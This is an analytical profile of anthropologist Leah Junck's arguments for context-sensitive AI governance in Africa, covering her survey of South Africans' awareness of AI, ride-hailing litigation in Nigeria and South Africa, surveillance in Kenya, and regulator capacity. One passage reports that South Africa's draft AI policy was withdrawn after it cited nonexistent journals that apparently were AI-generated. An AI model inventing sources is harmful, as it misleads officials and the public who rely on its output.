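# Leah Junck on grounding AI governance in African social contexts

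## Who Leah Junck is and what she argues

Leah Junck is a digital anthropologist, who studies how people live with computing technologies, and head of research at the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG), a research centre in South Africa. She studies AI governance in Africa, meaning the laws, strategies, standards and ethical principles that governments and companies use to try to control what AI systems do to people. She argues that these rules fail when their makers ignore local conditions and colonial history. She also argues that policymakers need the knowledge of people affected by AI before they decide, and that African institutions and publics should write norms as well as receive them.

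Responsible AI, a policy term in the debate Junck has joined, means developing and using AI in line with ethical principles and human rights. The Global North means the richer countries where most AI companies and AI rules originate, and the Global Majority is the rest of the world, where most people live. In *Anthropology and the AI-Turn in Global Governance*, Maria Sapignoli (2021) observed that Western countries and large technology companies had produced most of the guidelines meant for worldwide use. Critics of that arrangement ask for context-sensitive governance, which means making and applying rules for AI with knowledge of the languages, institutions, history and inequalities of the place where the rules will operate. A rule is locally grounded if it rests on evidence from the people and institutions of that place and on their decisions. A well-informed consultant in Geneva could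 write a context-sensitive rule for Kenya, but it would not be locally grounded. Junck wants AI rules to be both context-sensitive and locally grounded.

### From a dating app to AI in medicine

Junck worked on other subjects before she turned to AI. Her first two books were ethnographies, which are close descriptions of a group's life by a researcher who has spent time with its members. One was about male refugees in Cape Town who sold sex, and the other was about residents who patrolled the suburb of Observatory to deter crime. She also worked as a journalist and did policy-oriented health research at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, according to HUMA's profile, *Leah Davina Junck*.

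For her doctorate in social anthropology at the University of Cape Town, *Down the rabbit hole* (2021), Junck studied 25 people in the city who used Tinder, the dating app on which users accept or reject strangers' profiles with a swipe. She combined interviews with participant observation, which meant using the app herself, and she recruited people through it. In *Leah Junck takes the page 99 test*, Junck (2022) recalls that she put up a profile with a few pictures and an explanation of her research, thinking this would impose less on people than walking up to them. Far more people responded than she had expected, and she felt the pull of endless options that keeps ordinary users swiping. Then Tinder blocked her and, over eight email exchanges, gave no reason beyond pointing her to the community guidelines. She began to doubt that approaching people online was less intrusive, and wondered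 how those who had rejected her profile had seen her.

She tells this as a lesson about method. It is also a small example of a problem that recurs in her later work on governance, because a company applied its rule to her without telling her why and left her no useful way to contest the decision.

Junck's research on Tinder left her suspicious of neat categories. In *Gradual Realities* (2024), she writes that the app's yes-or-no swipe creates an illusion of clear distinctions, while using the app in a meaningful way is much less straightforward. In *Equivocally Tinder*, she objects to talk of digitisation that credits technologies with autonomy they lack, because it distracts from what people do with them.

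This way of working can show a policymaker what a technical plan leaves out. Jennifer Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of the subject, retells a case from before AI. From the 1960s, Sri Lanka's Mahaweli programme gave peasants irrigated farmland along a river. Settlers at the top of the system used too much water and left too little for those at the bottom. This was partly because of gravity, but the new scheme also lacked the area's long-established procedures for sharing water. Asking farmers how they used to divide the water would have revealed that gap, which an engineer's drawing would not show. Sapignoli makes a similar case for AI, arguing that ethnographers can watch how a company turns human rights principles into a product, or fails to, and can examine a system in its local setting before it causes harm.

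Junck's sample of twenty-five people who answered a profile on an app can show how a technology becomes part of someone's life, but not how common any experience is. Junck later turned to a national survey in South Africa for that.

After the doctorate she took a postdoctoral fellowship, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, at HUMA, the University of Cape Town's humanities institute. HUMA ran a programme on AI and the future of African hospitals whose questions included "Who is coding, for whom, in the interest of what". Junck's part concerned AI in medical training in Mozambique. In the abstract of her June 2022 conference paper, *Burlesque crossroad visions*, Junck (2022) argues that prominent ways of talking about "AI solutions" for health care in formerly colonised countries depend on "burlesque visions of a historical crossroads". She means caricatures of development that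 recall the colonial past. She contrasts these with the more nuanced ways in which people may understand and live with data, and asks which conceptions of care and well-being developers should encode in medical technologies and which they should leave out. She thinks AI in caregiving unsettles values including privacy, compassion and trust. The abstract should not count as evidence about Mozambique, because in it she poses a research question and describes no Mozambican clinic, nurse or patient.

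In *How to use health technologies to "kill one little deer"*, a later and more concrete essay for the anthropology site Allegra Lab, Junck (2023) follows her mother through a cancer diagnosis. A mammogram and an ultrasound had shown nothing. Her mother's gynaecologist, who knew her history of breast cancer and had noticed a visible irregularity, ordered an MRI anyway, which picked something up. The surgeon could not find the spot on ultrasound, so he took five samples by guesswork instead of one, but none were usable. Only a later procedure, with a wire inserted during an MRI, produced an accurate sample.

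Junck draws two conflicting lessons from the case. Sitting with her books on the social aspects of AI, she found that she would have welcomed an algorithm to guide the surgeon's needle. Yet an automated system working from the mammogram alone would have closed the case at the start. It stayed open because the gynaecologist could "expertly improvise", departing from the checklist based on experience and a relationship with the patient. One patient's story cannot show how often checklists fail, or how often improvising doctors order useless scans, but it illustrates Junck's relational approach. She judges a technology by how it affects relationships of care, trust and power, and not only by its technical properties. The MRI machine worked, and the failure she cares about was how the doctors spoke to her mother and left her waiting.

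### GCG and its money

Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke founded the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) in early 2024 with the stated mission of reducing global inequalities that AI makes worse. The centre runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which does research, teaching and policy advice, and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries' commitments against human rights benchmarks. The index's first edition covered 138 countries, 41 of them African, according to GCG's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). GCG staff have sat on the bodies that drafted AI strategies for Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union, so the centre helps make the kind of policy that Junck examines.

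The Global Center on AI Governance lists seven funders in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026): Canada's International Development Research Centre, the Canadian government, Britain's foreign ministry, the Gates Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, the German development agency GIZ and South Africa's science department, which is the only African funder. The center lists Google and Meta separately as partners, but both have commissioned work from it. Google commissioned model frameworks for regulation and a training toolkit for African data protection authorities. Meta commissioned a study of AI in Africa and a report on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. A Meta privacy director also sits on the center's advisory board.

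These arrangements matter because Junck criticises them in general terms. She writes that civil society in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa has to work with "donors determining agendas based on profit interests, rather than cooperation", and she asks for long-term, flexible funding for community-led projects. Her employer, GCG, depends on the kind of funding she worries about, and her essay opens with a disclosure that foundations and corporations support it. Nothing in the record suggests that a funder shaped her conclusions, several of which are unwelcome to technology companies. Still, this dependence is relevant when GCG describes itself as independent, and it perhaps also illustrates her point.

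Some of Junck's work is co-written, so its arguments may not be hers alone. She led the South African survey, wrote up its results with Imani Maliti, and wrote about them for a wider audience with Adams. The Atlantic Council commissioned a report on technology policy and democracy in five African countries, which she wrote with Ayantola Alayande and Samuel Segun. The fullest source for her own views is an essay she wrote alone for the online magazine Tech Policy Press in June 2026.

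### The argument of the 2026 essay

In *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present*, Junck (2026) uses the cancellation of RightsCon, an annual meeting of digital rights experts, to ask who makes digital rights in Africa. The organisers called off the meeting, planned for Zambia in May 2026, after reports that China had pressed the Zambian government. Junck's theme is norm-setting, which means deciding what conduct is acceptable, what counts as harm, and who is owed a remedy. Because the reported pressure came from Beijing and worked through an African government, the example fits this theme better than it fits a simple story of North against South.

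Junck begins by pointing out that AI is spreading quickly in Africa, while 30 of the 40 countries she counts in the 2024 edition of GCG's own index lack robust safeguards. She warns that ethics frameworks are prone to becoming "a mere façade" if they ignore local conditions and how colonial memory still shapes digital systems and people's experience of them.

Her reasons are partly practical. A labour law does not protect ride-hailing drivers if its definition of labour excludes platform work. Much of what African and international bodies have agreed is soft law, meaning declarations, strategies and guidelines that state ideals but carry no penalties. The courts that could give these agreements force often lack money or independence. These are good reasons to expect even good principles to fail, but they do not yet show that the principles themselves were wrong, because a framework drafted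 entirely in Lagos would also fail if the courts were underfunded.

Junck's case depends more on its historical argument. Digital colonialism is the claim that today's extraction of data, labour and resources continues colonial patterns. Junck argues that established powers long framed Africa as "other" and paid attention to it mainly for economic gain. In her view, the digital economy still treats natural resources as free to take and assumes that labour and data need no fair compensation. Both assumptions mirror dynamics that go back to the colonial partition of Africa. Institutional inertia and ignorance about the continent can continue the pattern without anyone intending it. She concludes that decision-makers must actively work against it, since rules that treat present bargaining positions as a neutral starting point will preserve it.

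She adds that undersea internet cables trace routes once used in the slave trade. This is weak evidence, since coasts and harbours constrain both ships and cables. The important claim is about compensation, and researchers can test it by finding out what data workers earn, who owns the infrastructure and where the profits go. Junck asserts the continuity more than she measures it. If the problem is weak bargaining power, competition and labour law may help whatever its origin. Junck's history adds a reason to change who makes those laws as well as what they contain.

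Junck therefore wants governance to look ahead, above all in labour and health. People in Africa usually pursue justice only after a technology has harmed them, and then they wait. To Junck, a wait-and-see policy treats people at the margins as disposable, because they are the ones harmed while others wait to see what a technology does. She wants qualitative insight from the people most affected, or from those who represent them, to enter policy and design discussions before "weighty decisions" are made. One of her examples is Uganda's trials of medicine delivery by drone. The trials are meant to extend care to remote areas, but she writes that they also raise questions about community acceptance, thin rules on data safety and access, and investment that tends to be short-term.

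A ministry could act on most of this by talking to patients and health workers before it signs a contract. But Junck does not explain who may speak for an affected group, or what officials should do when its members disagree. Limited knowledge of the technology could also make consultation harder, as the survey she led found that many South Africans barely know the term AI. Her proposal could still work, because people can describe how a technology affects them without knowing how it works. A driver who explains how an app cut her pay, for example, is offering the sort of knowledge Junck has in mind, even if she doesn't know what an algorithm is.

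Junck's most ambitious claim is that global debates cast Africa as a landscape of opportunity and risk "but rarely as a site ...". As a result, individuals do not know where to seek redress, and companies define fairness largely on their own terms. Yet Africans already make norms. Litigants challenge internet shutdowns, surveillance and labour practices in court, and regional human rights bodies help to set the agenda. When Mali moved from French to indigenous languages, the organisation RobotsMali used AI to produce teaching materials that reflected what communities expected. Junck uses the term "tech justice" for the wider, continuing struggle over who benefits from technology, who is harmed by it and who obtains redress. Much of her material on tech justice comes from a team-written GCG study of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa.

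"Africa" in this claim includes parties with opposed interests. Junck recognises this when she warns of legal loopholes that permit surveillance and control of information in the name of security, so she cannot mean that every decision by an African government deserves deference. She wants the public and community organisations to help set norms and hold governments to account, but she offers no rule for cases in which a parliament and a protest movement disagree.

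### Two readings of "context-sensitive"

A call for context-sensitive rules can mean that different places should have different principles, or that everyone should share the same principles and apply them with local knowledge. One principle might be that workers are entitled to know why an app has cut their pay. Under the first reading, Nigeria might replace it with another, perhaps a claim that belongs to drivers as a group. Under the second, Nigeria would keep it and make sure that the explanation is in a language the drivers read and that they can afford to complain.

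Most of Junck's proposals depend on shared principles. She asks how national and regional regulations can be "harmonized and actioned", and harmonising them would make little sense if each place needed its own principles. She also recommends regional model frameworks and wants coalitions that put norms into practice. She accepts that helping communities at scale requires abstractions and asks that these stay grounded in people's lives.

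Elsewhere she goes further, writing that norm-setting in Africa depends less on adjusting best practices than on power, on "who sets the terms and tone, whose knowledge is valued". This is compatible with shared principles as long as Africans help write them, but it rules out Africa only adding local detail to principles written in the North.

The best evidence for a more radical reading of Junck is *Almost Human*, her November 2025 essay for the Global Center on AI Governance. She criticises the makers of agentic AI, systems that plan and act with little supervision, for treating "human" as a fixed benchmark that a machine can approach. Drawing on the anthropologist Francis Nyamnjoh, who supervised her *Down the Rabbit Hole*, she describes being human as something people sustain in one another. Nyamnjoh calls this conviviality, meaning that people depend on each other and never finish learning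 to live different lives side by side. Societies do not recognise everyone as equally human. Refugees wait in bureaucratic limbo, for example, and violence against sex workers draws little protest.

Junck's examples rely on a universal standard even where her theory questions one. She brings up the refugees and the sex workers to object to how others treat them, and the objection makes sense only if they are owed the same recognition as anyone else. So even if "human" has no neutral meaning, that need not undermine principles of human rights. Together, her texts support shared principles, written partly by Africans and applied with local knowledge, and give little support to a separate ethics for Africa.

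## South Africa: what a national survey shows about public understanding of AI

Junck wants policymakers to learn from the people AI affects before they decide. Her research with 25 Tinder users could not show how much those people know about AI, but a national survey gives a better idea. The Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a South African public research body, has run the South African Social Attitudes Survey every year since 2003. GCG designed a set of questions about AI for the 2024/25 round, and Junck led the study. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

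The HSRC lists seven authors for that report. The policy advice comes from *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI*, an article by Junck and Adams (2025) for the news site The Conversation.

### What people told the interviewers

HSRC's fieldworkers interviewed 3,095 people aged 16 and over, in urban and rural areas of all nine provinces, in the official language each person preferred. Some questions offered fixed answers and others let people reply in their own words. For a study of public attitudes to science, HSRC's survey team held hour-long, face-to-face interviews in people's homes. That method would suit a survey about AI too, because home visits reach people who are rarely or never online.

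In the 2024/25 round, 37% had never heard of AI, and another 36% had heard of it but said they knew very little about it. Junck and Adams add the two figures and conclude that the term "AI" barely registers for 73% of South Africans. But this total combines two rather different groups, since someone who has used a chatbot for months might still say they know very little about AI.

If HSRC had picked respondents at random from the whole country, the 95% margin of error on the 37% would be 1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 3,095), or about 1.7 percentage points. To save travel, though, fieldworkers in household surveys usually interview several households in each of a limited number of areas. Neighbours tend to have similar schooling, income and internet access, so each extra interview in the same area adds less information. The resulting increase in variance is called the design effect. A design effect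 of 2, used here only as an illustration, would widen the margin to 1.7 × √2, or 2.4 points. The true share would still probably lie between about 35% and 39%, so sampling error matters less than how people understood the question.

Most of what people knew about AI came from social media. Only 4% learned about it through formal education and 2% through their workplace or professional training.

Nearly 47% thought AI's effect on society was largely positive, and 40% leaned neither way. The remaining 13% or so included those who thought it harmful. The optimism seems poorly grounded, since only 27% claimed to know more than a very little about AI. If interviewers asked everyone about AI's effect, at least a fifth of all respondents thought it was largely positive while knowing little or nothing about AI. Junck and Adams do not say whether interviewers first explained AI to people who had never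 heard of it, which could have affected the answers a good deal.

People had clearer worries about more concrete matters. They feared that machines would replace or devalue them at work, and that scammers would target them. But they also hoped AI would create jobs and improve health over the next ten years. They looked to big technology companies for connectivity and employment, and trusted the government most to use AI in health and education. They wanted limits in both of those areas, opposing the use of AI for care tasks without supervision and wanting to preserve learning based on human experience. They also worried about data privacy on social media and about what children see there.

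Trusting a public hospital more than a company is compatible with not wanting a machine left alone with a patient. Junck and Adams give no percentages for these views, so readers can't tell whether a majority or only a vocal few held them.

They also give only national totals. The full report has a particular focus on gender, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. National totals can hide large differences between groups such as office workers in Johannesburg and pensioners in rural Limpopo. A ministry planning an information campaign would need to know those differences before choosing a language or a radio station.

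### Why Google's survey looks so different

In January 2026, a survey for Google found what seems to be the opposite. Malinga (2026), in *AI use in SA surges across learning, work, life decisions*, reported that South Africans were adopting AI faster than the global average and that 70% of adults had used an AI chatbot. The polling company Ipsos (2026) ran the survey online in 21 countries.

| | Junck and colleagues | Ipsos, for Google |
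|---|---|---|
| When | 2024/25 survey round | 22 September to 10 October 2025 |
| Who | 3,095 people aged 16 and over | About 1,000 adults aged 18 and over |
| How | Fieldworkers' interviews with a nationally representative sample | Online, with a non-probability sample |
| Result | 37% had never heard of AI; 36% knew very little | 70% had used an AI chatbot |

Ipsos found its South African respondents through online panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys, and through "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing the web. It then weighted the answers to match the population by gender, age, region and, where it had the data, education. Weighting can correct for having too few older women in the sample, for example, but not for the absence of people who never go online, since none of them took part. Ipsos puts the uncertainty at plus or minus 5.3 points, but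 this covers only random variation and doesn't account for the missing offline population either.

If three-quarters of adults were online and nobody offline had used a chatbot, the 70% would fall to a little over half of all adults. In the HSRC survey 63% had at least heard of AI, so both results could be right. Panel members may also be keener on technology than other internet users, which would lower the national figure further.

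The survey date also matters. Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI* reports that 55% of South African respondents in the previous wave of the Google survey, released in 2025, had used generative AI in the past year. The rise to 70% suggests that time could account for roughly 15 points, if the two waves asked about use in much the same way. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) shows that use rose across emerging markets too, from 47% in 2023 to 74% in 2025.

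Sampling and timing can explain much of the apparent conflict, but nobody can say exactly how much each explains, because one survey asked about knowledge and the other about use. In a 14-country study that asked about opinion, more than three-quarters of people in South Africa said AI was useful, as reported in Engineering News' *More than three-quarters of people in South Africa say AI is useful*. The sponsors of the two main surveys also had some use for the results, since Google sells AI products and GCG runs courses on AI governance.

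For a government writing rules for the whole population, the HSRC survey is the better guide to who is missing from the debate, but it is quickly going out of date. If AI use among people online rose by 15 points between two waves of one poll, the 37% who had never heard of AI in 2024/25 may be a much smaller group by now, and the survey would have to be repeated to find out how much smaller.

GCG hopes to run the study in other African countries. For now, the closest comparisons measure different things. In Nigeria, *Investigating Artificial Intelligence Digital Sovereignty in Mobile Shopping Apps* (2026) found that nearly 41% of respondents had never knowingly interacted with AI, while just over 25% did so more than once a week. Only 7% reported using it in government services and 12% in health care. The 41% is not directly comparable to South Africa's 37%, because a person can have heard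 of AI without ever knowingly using it.

### Can people govern what they have barely heard of?

Junck and Adams argue that AI literacy, meaning enough knowledge to understand and question the technology, should start from a shared language and from people's daily concerns and hopes. They cite a free online course from the Indian Institute of Technology that trains teachers, who then pass the material on to pupils. In their South African example, the University of the Western Cape worked with a theatre company and a high school to make *The Final Spring*, a play about a robot. They think stories can make technical ideas familiar in a way that fits local culture. They also want companies to build AI with local communities, and they want civil society groups and researchers to track harms and raise the alarm when someone evades accountability.

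These are sensible suggestions, but Junck and Adams offer no evidence that the play or the course changed what anyone understood. A teacher's course also takes a long time to reach a 50-year-old who left school decades ago. They recognize this and ask for information that reaches older people too. But most people learn about AI from social media, and Junck and Adams make no specific proposal for improving the information there.

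A sceptic about public consultation could use the survey against Junck, arguing that the 37% of the population who have never heard of AI can hardly help write rules for it, and that the government might do better to ask engineers and lawyers. Junck and Adams accept much of this. They write that "a lack of basic knowledge prevents meaningful public debate about AI", and that people have no shared language in which to question its use.

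They argue, however, that policymakers should not wait until the public is better informed, because waiting would leave the least informed people with the least protection. Public opinion is still forming, so policymakers have a chance to shape AI around people's needs. People who know little about AI are also vulnerable to hype, misinformation and exploitation, and AI is already used in credit scoring and health care, whether or not they know the term.

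That reply shows why the public needs information and protection, but not that the public has anything to teach the government. The answers about care and schooling are better evidence of that, because respondents set limits that take no technical knowledge to state. Like the driver whose app cut her pay, they can report a harm without knowing how the system works. Specialists would still have to work out how to meet their demands, because respondents can't say how a company should test that system for errors.

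*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), a survey across several countries, found that even practitioners, students and people in institutions with a stake in the subject had limited familiarity with AI policies. Respondents still broadly agreed that governments should tailor AI regulation to African social, economic and cultural conditions. This is mild support for Junck, since few people would object to tailoring when nobody has asked them what they would give up for it. But allowing only people who know AI policy to help make it would exclude many professionals as well as members of the general public.

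The objection does mean a minister shouldn't cite the 47% as public approval of AI, because too many of those people may have been guessing. Officials would learn more if they described a particular use, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice at a clinic, and let people ask questions about it before asking what they would accept.

### A national policy that has to start again

As of early December 2026, South Africa has no finished national AI policy. When Junck and Adams wrote in September 2025, the government had published a policy framework and was moving towards a national strategy. It opened a full draft for public comment on 10 April 2026, with responses due by 10 June. The communications department called the draft a work in progress that would need extensive consultation with "local and international experts and interest groups", as quoted in UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa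 National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

South Africa's draft AI policy was withdrawn after 16 days. The news outlet News24 found that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist, according to ITWeb, and Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that the references appeared to be AI-generated. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, as quoted in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the text, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Junck asks for rules based on local evidence, but parts of this draft had no evidence behind them, even though she and Adams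 had published findings about South Africans seven months earlier.

The new version may also have a different structure. In July the government planned to issue guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy (van Rooyen, 2026, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*). That could suit the survey's findings, since those who run clinics and schools should handle people's worries about care and schooling. But it could also leave a ride-hailing driver or a borrower unsure which sector's strategy covers them.

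In September, Malatsi promised to submit the new draft to Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. The public will not see the draft until Cabinet approves it for comment, which will happen in March 2027 at the earliest, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in November the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament they had no mandate to brief them, while the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

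It is unclear whether the survey influenced the withdrawn draft. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, says that researchers funded by AI4D, which also paid for the survey, contributed to South Africa's national policy, but it does not name them. The redraft could still use the findings. They also suggest that another notice in the Government Gazette will not be enough, since people who have never heard of AI are unlikely to comment on an AI policy. The HSRC's fieldworkers reached such people by visiting them and asking questions in their own languages, and the government could do the same.

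## Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa: why rights on paper often fail in practice

People who understand AI still need rules that someone enforces. In March 2026, the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) and the Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria published *Advancing Tech Justice in Africa*, a Luminate-funded report on why enforcement so often fails in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. The team mapped norms from the African Union, smaller regional bodies and courts, then documented what happened to them in the three countries (Global Center on AI Governance, 2026).

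The team chose these countries for their regional influence and the digital investment they attract, according to the news site Khusoko, which covered the launch. The three countries aren't typical of Africa, and countries with less money for regulators may do worse. Case studies like these can show how a remedy fails, but they can't establish how often that happens.

The team found that strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits intended to change the law for others too, is gaining ground. But enforcement is patchy, governments are slow to ratify important agreements, and people have few ways to obtain a remedy. In her June essay, Junck draws on this work to argue more broadly that tech justice "hinges less on access to tools than on power", by which she means whose well-being digital systems serve and whether institutions can put principles into practice for the people affected. The team's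 findings about courts and regulators don't depend on her account of power.

### Nigeria: drivers who could not prove their case

Nigeria has labour laws and a Data Protection Act, but ride-hailing companies class their drivers as independent contractors, so the drivers don't get the protections that employees have. Khusoko reports that drivers pay for fuel, equipment and accidents, while algorithms set their pay and deactivate their accounts without explanation or appeal.

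In November 2017, two drivers, Oladapo Olatunji and Daniel John, sued in the National Industrial Court of Nigeria on behalf of all drivers for Uber and Taxify, a rival now called Bolt. They asked the court to declare that the drivers were employees and entitled to benefits. Their lawyers used an originating summons, a procedure in which a judge decides mainly on written papers. According to the judgment, John supported the claim with a 19-paragraph affidavit and attached no exhibits.

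The court dismissed the case on 4 December 2018 because the drivers had not proved an employment relationship, according to TechCabal's *Uber and Bolt vs drivers union*. The dismissal left drivers' legal status unsettled, as the law firm Perchstone & Graeys pointed out in its *Employment Law Newsletter* (2019).

A Nigerian court applied Nigerian law and the claimants brought too little evidence, so this result can't be blamed on a foreign rule. Contracts, pay records and deactivation messages might have helped them. But the companies held the best evidence of how much control they had over drivers, which was how their software assigned trips and set fares. An opaque algorithm can therefore cut a driver's pay and also leave her without the evidence she would need in court.

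Drivers have since tried other approaches. In May 2025 their union, the Amalgamated Union of App-Based Transporters of Nigeria, petitioned the National Assembly over misclassification and safety, as reported in News Express' *Drivers petition National Assembly over corporate abuse by Uber, Bolt, InDrive*. Uber left Nigeria on 2 September 2026, citing a review of its business, according to Daily Trust's *Nigeria* (2026). In October the union began an indefinite strike in Lagos over fares, commissions, deductions and welfare, according to Onu's *Lagos E-Hailing Drivers Begin Indefinite Strike* (2026).

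Isiaka Agbaje, a Lagos driver quoted in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), worked nearly 14 hours a day and could barely feed his family. He said things had got worse since Uber left. His is only one account, but it suggests that any government that wants to protect drivers has to consider both the harm done by a platform's terms and the harm its departure can cause.

Nigerian regulators had more success against Meta. Olatunji and John had gone to court with an affidavit, whereas the country's consumer protection and data protection commissions spent 38 months investigating the company and gathering evidence. The consumer protection commission imposed a $220 million penalty for discriminatory and exploitative practices, including sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation. A tribunal rejected Meta's appeal in April 2025, Khusoko reports, and Meta threatened to withdraw its services from the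 country.

### Kenya: organising and being watched

Kenyans have used their good internet access to organise. Junck cites #EndFemicideKE, a campaign against the killing of women, and #RejectFinanceBill2024, which opposed a tax bill. She adds that the same tools exposed women to online violence and activists to more surveillance. Kenyan civil society groups also raised online violence against women and human rights defenders in APC's *Kenya UPR joint stakeholder report 2024* (2024), submitted to the United Nations process in which states review one another's human rights records.

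Kenya also has a Data Protection Act, but according to Khusoko, the authorities used digital surveillance tools to track protests over the cost of living. Kenya has also put $219 million into "smart city" systems, according to *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* by CIPESA, an African organisation that studies technology policy. Such systems link street cameras to command centres and add tools like facial recognition and number-plate readers. Because governments often keep surveillance budgets secret, CIPESA thinks they spend more than the known totals.

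A protester who believes the police tracked her could complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Either way, she has to know, or at least be able to show, that someone recorded her, which is hard when surveillance is secret. She would also be asking one part of the state to act against another. A woman who receives threats online is usually up against a private person, whom she may be unable to identify. She needs the same police the protester fears to investigate. Giving the police more power over online speech could therefore help her but endanger the protester.

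The third harm Junck mentions is that the needs of rural communities are gradually overlooked as political information and public services move online. This is harder to take to court because it can happen without any single official or company breaking the law. A data protection law is of little use here. Villagers would be better served by an office that stays open, or by a ministry that asks rural people what they need before it closes one.

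### South Africa: good law and a small regulator

South Africa has some of the continent's strongest stated norms. Its Protection of Personal Information Act limits what organisations may do with people's data, and an Information Regulator enforces it. Mukelani Dimba, an official at the regulator, said at the launch that it has about 100 staff to oversee more than three million data processors, Khusoko reports. The regulator has fined the justice department $279,000 for breaking the Act, but it can inspect only a tiny fraction of the organisations it covers.

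Its reach is also uncertain. Before the 2024 national elections, civil society organisations asked four large platforms what they were doing to protect the vote. Three refused to answer, arguing that the regulator had no jurisdiction over companies based abroad. The investigation stalled before anyone examined the substance of the complaints. The organisations knew their rights and used them, so better public education would not have helped.

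Many other South Africans face obstacles earlier. Junck writes that inequality and language barriers lead many people to experience the digital economy as extractive. People can't easily contest terms written in a language they don't read well, and the survey Junck led suggests that many would not recognise AI as the thing to complain about. Junck does see a hopeful trend, which is that technology ventures led by South Africans offer workers the most protection.

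South African drivers, like Nigerian ones, have lost in court. In 2018 the Labour Court held that drivers were not employees of Uber SA, the company's local arm, under the Labour Relations Act. They therefore had no protection against unfair dismissal, according to BIICL's *Uber South Africa Technology Services (Pty) Ltd v NUPSAW*. The Nigerian drivers lost for lack of evidence, so help with gathering it might allow the next claim to succeed. The South African drivers did not meet the statute's definition of an employee, so they may need parliament to change the law.

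The South African Human Rights Commission offers a better example of what a local institution can do. It noticed that computers could not read many public documents, which kept African sources out of the data that companies use to train language models. It audited the documents without waiting for a complaint and took its findings to the minister. By March 2025 government publishers had promised to make all their online documents accessible, Khusoko reports. The commission did not need a fine or a lawsuit, but it was asking the government for something cheap that threatened nobody's profits.

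### Mali and Egypt: what local grounding can and cannot do

Junck's essay briefly describes how RobotsMali's teaching materials filled a sudden gap when Mali's change of language required new curricula written from scratch. Local knowledge mattered because it was a large part of the product. A reading book in Bambara is no use if children don't recognise the words or the world it describes. But local knowledge doesn't pay teachers, and Junck warns that whether such projects can grow fairly will depend on sustained support for educators and long-term planning for equity.

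Egypt is a harder case for Junck. When Uber bought its rival Careem, the national competition authority attached conditions, including limits on pricing and closer oversight of data practices. The decision had some local grounding, since an Egyptian regulator was applying rules to an Egyptian market. Junck still judges that the merger concentrated power in ways that may worsen drivers' conditions and give the company more control over consumers' data.

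Her "may" is important because she gives no figures for drivers' pay before and after the purchase. The conditions could have prevented something worse, but they could not restore the choice drivers lost when two competing apps came under one owner. Only blocking the purchase would have preserved that choice. If Junck is right, the regulator lacked the will or the power to block it, and knowing more about Cairo's drivers would not necessarily have given it either.

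### What Junck asks African policymakers to do

Junck presents several of her recommendations as priorities that follow from the team's report. They include long-term investment in digital literacy and rights awareness, support for legal expertise and litigation, and regional model frameworks, which are template rules that countries can adapt. She also asks for implementation plans that define each body's role, and for funding for research and documentation. Speaking for herself, she calls for action before harm occurs and for long-term, flexible funding of community groups.

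The Nigerian lawsuit is the best argument for litigation support. A fund that paid for lawyers, expert witnesses and the collection of drivers' records could have given the judge evidence to rule on. Even a defeat on the merits would have shown the National Assembly what to change. Short project grants are poorly suited to this work because the regulators' case against Meta took over three years before the appeal began.

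Acting early would have been easier still. Before ride-hailing apps became established, a transport ministry could have asked drivers what it costs them to lose an account for a week, then required every platform to give reasons and hear appeals. According to The Citizen's *Do data centres harm our human rights?*, South Africa's Human Rights Commission is trying something similar with data centres. It has asked residents, community groups, technology companies and environmental experts about the industry's use of resources. The country already had 56 data centres by mid-2025, so the inquiry isn't very early, but it may still influence where and how companies build the next ones.

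Defined roles matter when several bodies are responsible for the same problem. A complaint about a child's privacy, online safety and exposure to harmful broadcasts could involve several South African regulators. Four of them now meet in a forum that lets them respond together, so a parent doesn't have to contact each one. Khusoko describes the forum as a possible model for the region.

Literacy is probably the weakest of Junck's proposals on its own. Drivers who know their rights can complain, but the company can ignore them if the regulator has no one to read their complaints. Junck mentions strengthening institutions elsewhere in the essay, but her list of priorities doesn't include larger budgets for regulators. South Africa's Information Regulator, which has 100 people to oversee three million organisations, may need a larger budget more than anything on the list.

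### Is the problem context or enforcement?

Much of this evidence could support a simpler argument than Junck's. The laws in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa are reasonable but lack staff, money, evidence and political will, which locally written rules would need too. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) uses Kenya and Ethiopia as examples of the harm caused by weak institutions, and treats the pattern as continent-wide.

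Some borrowed ideas also seem to work once somebody enforces them. Pollicy (2025) attributes much of the shape of African data laws to the "Brussels effect", in which European Union rules become standards elsewhere. If that is right, the Nigerian finding that Meta shared data without authorisation probably owes something to European ideas about consent, but Nigerians still gained from it. Khusoko complains that Meta gave European users ways to opt out that it denied to Nigerians, which is a demand for equal treatment under a shared principle.

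Local authorship doesn't guarantee quality either. South African officials produced the draft AI policy with the fake references. In *The illusion of African AI sovereignty*, Moloto (2026) links that scandal to the danger of technological subjugation, but dependence on foreign software doesn't explain why nobody checked the references.

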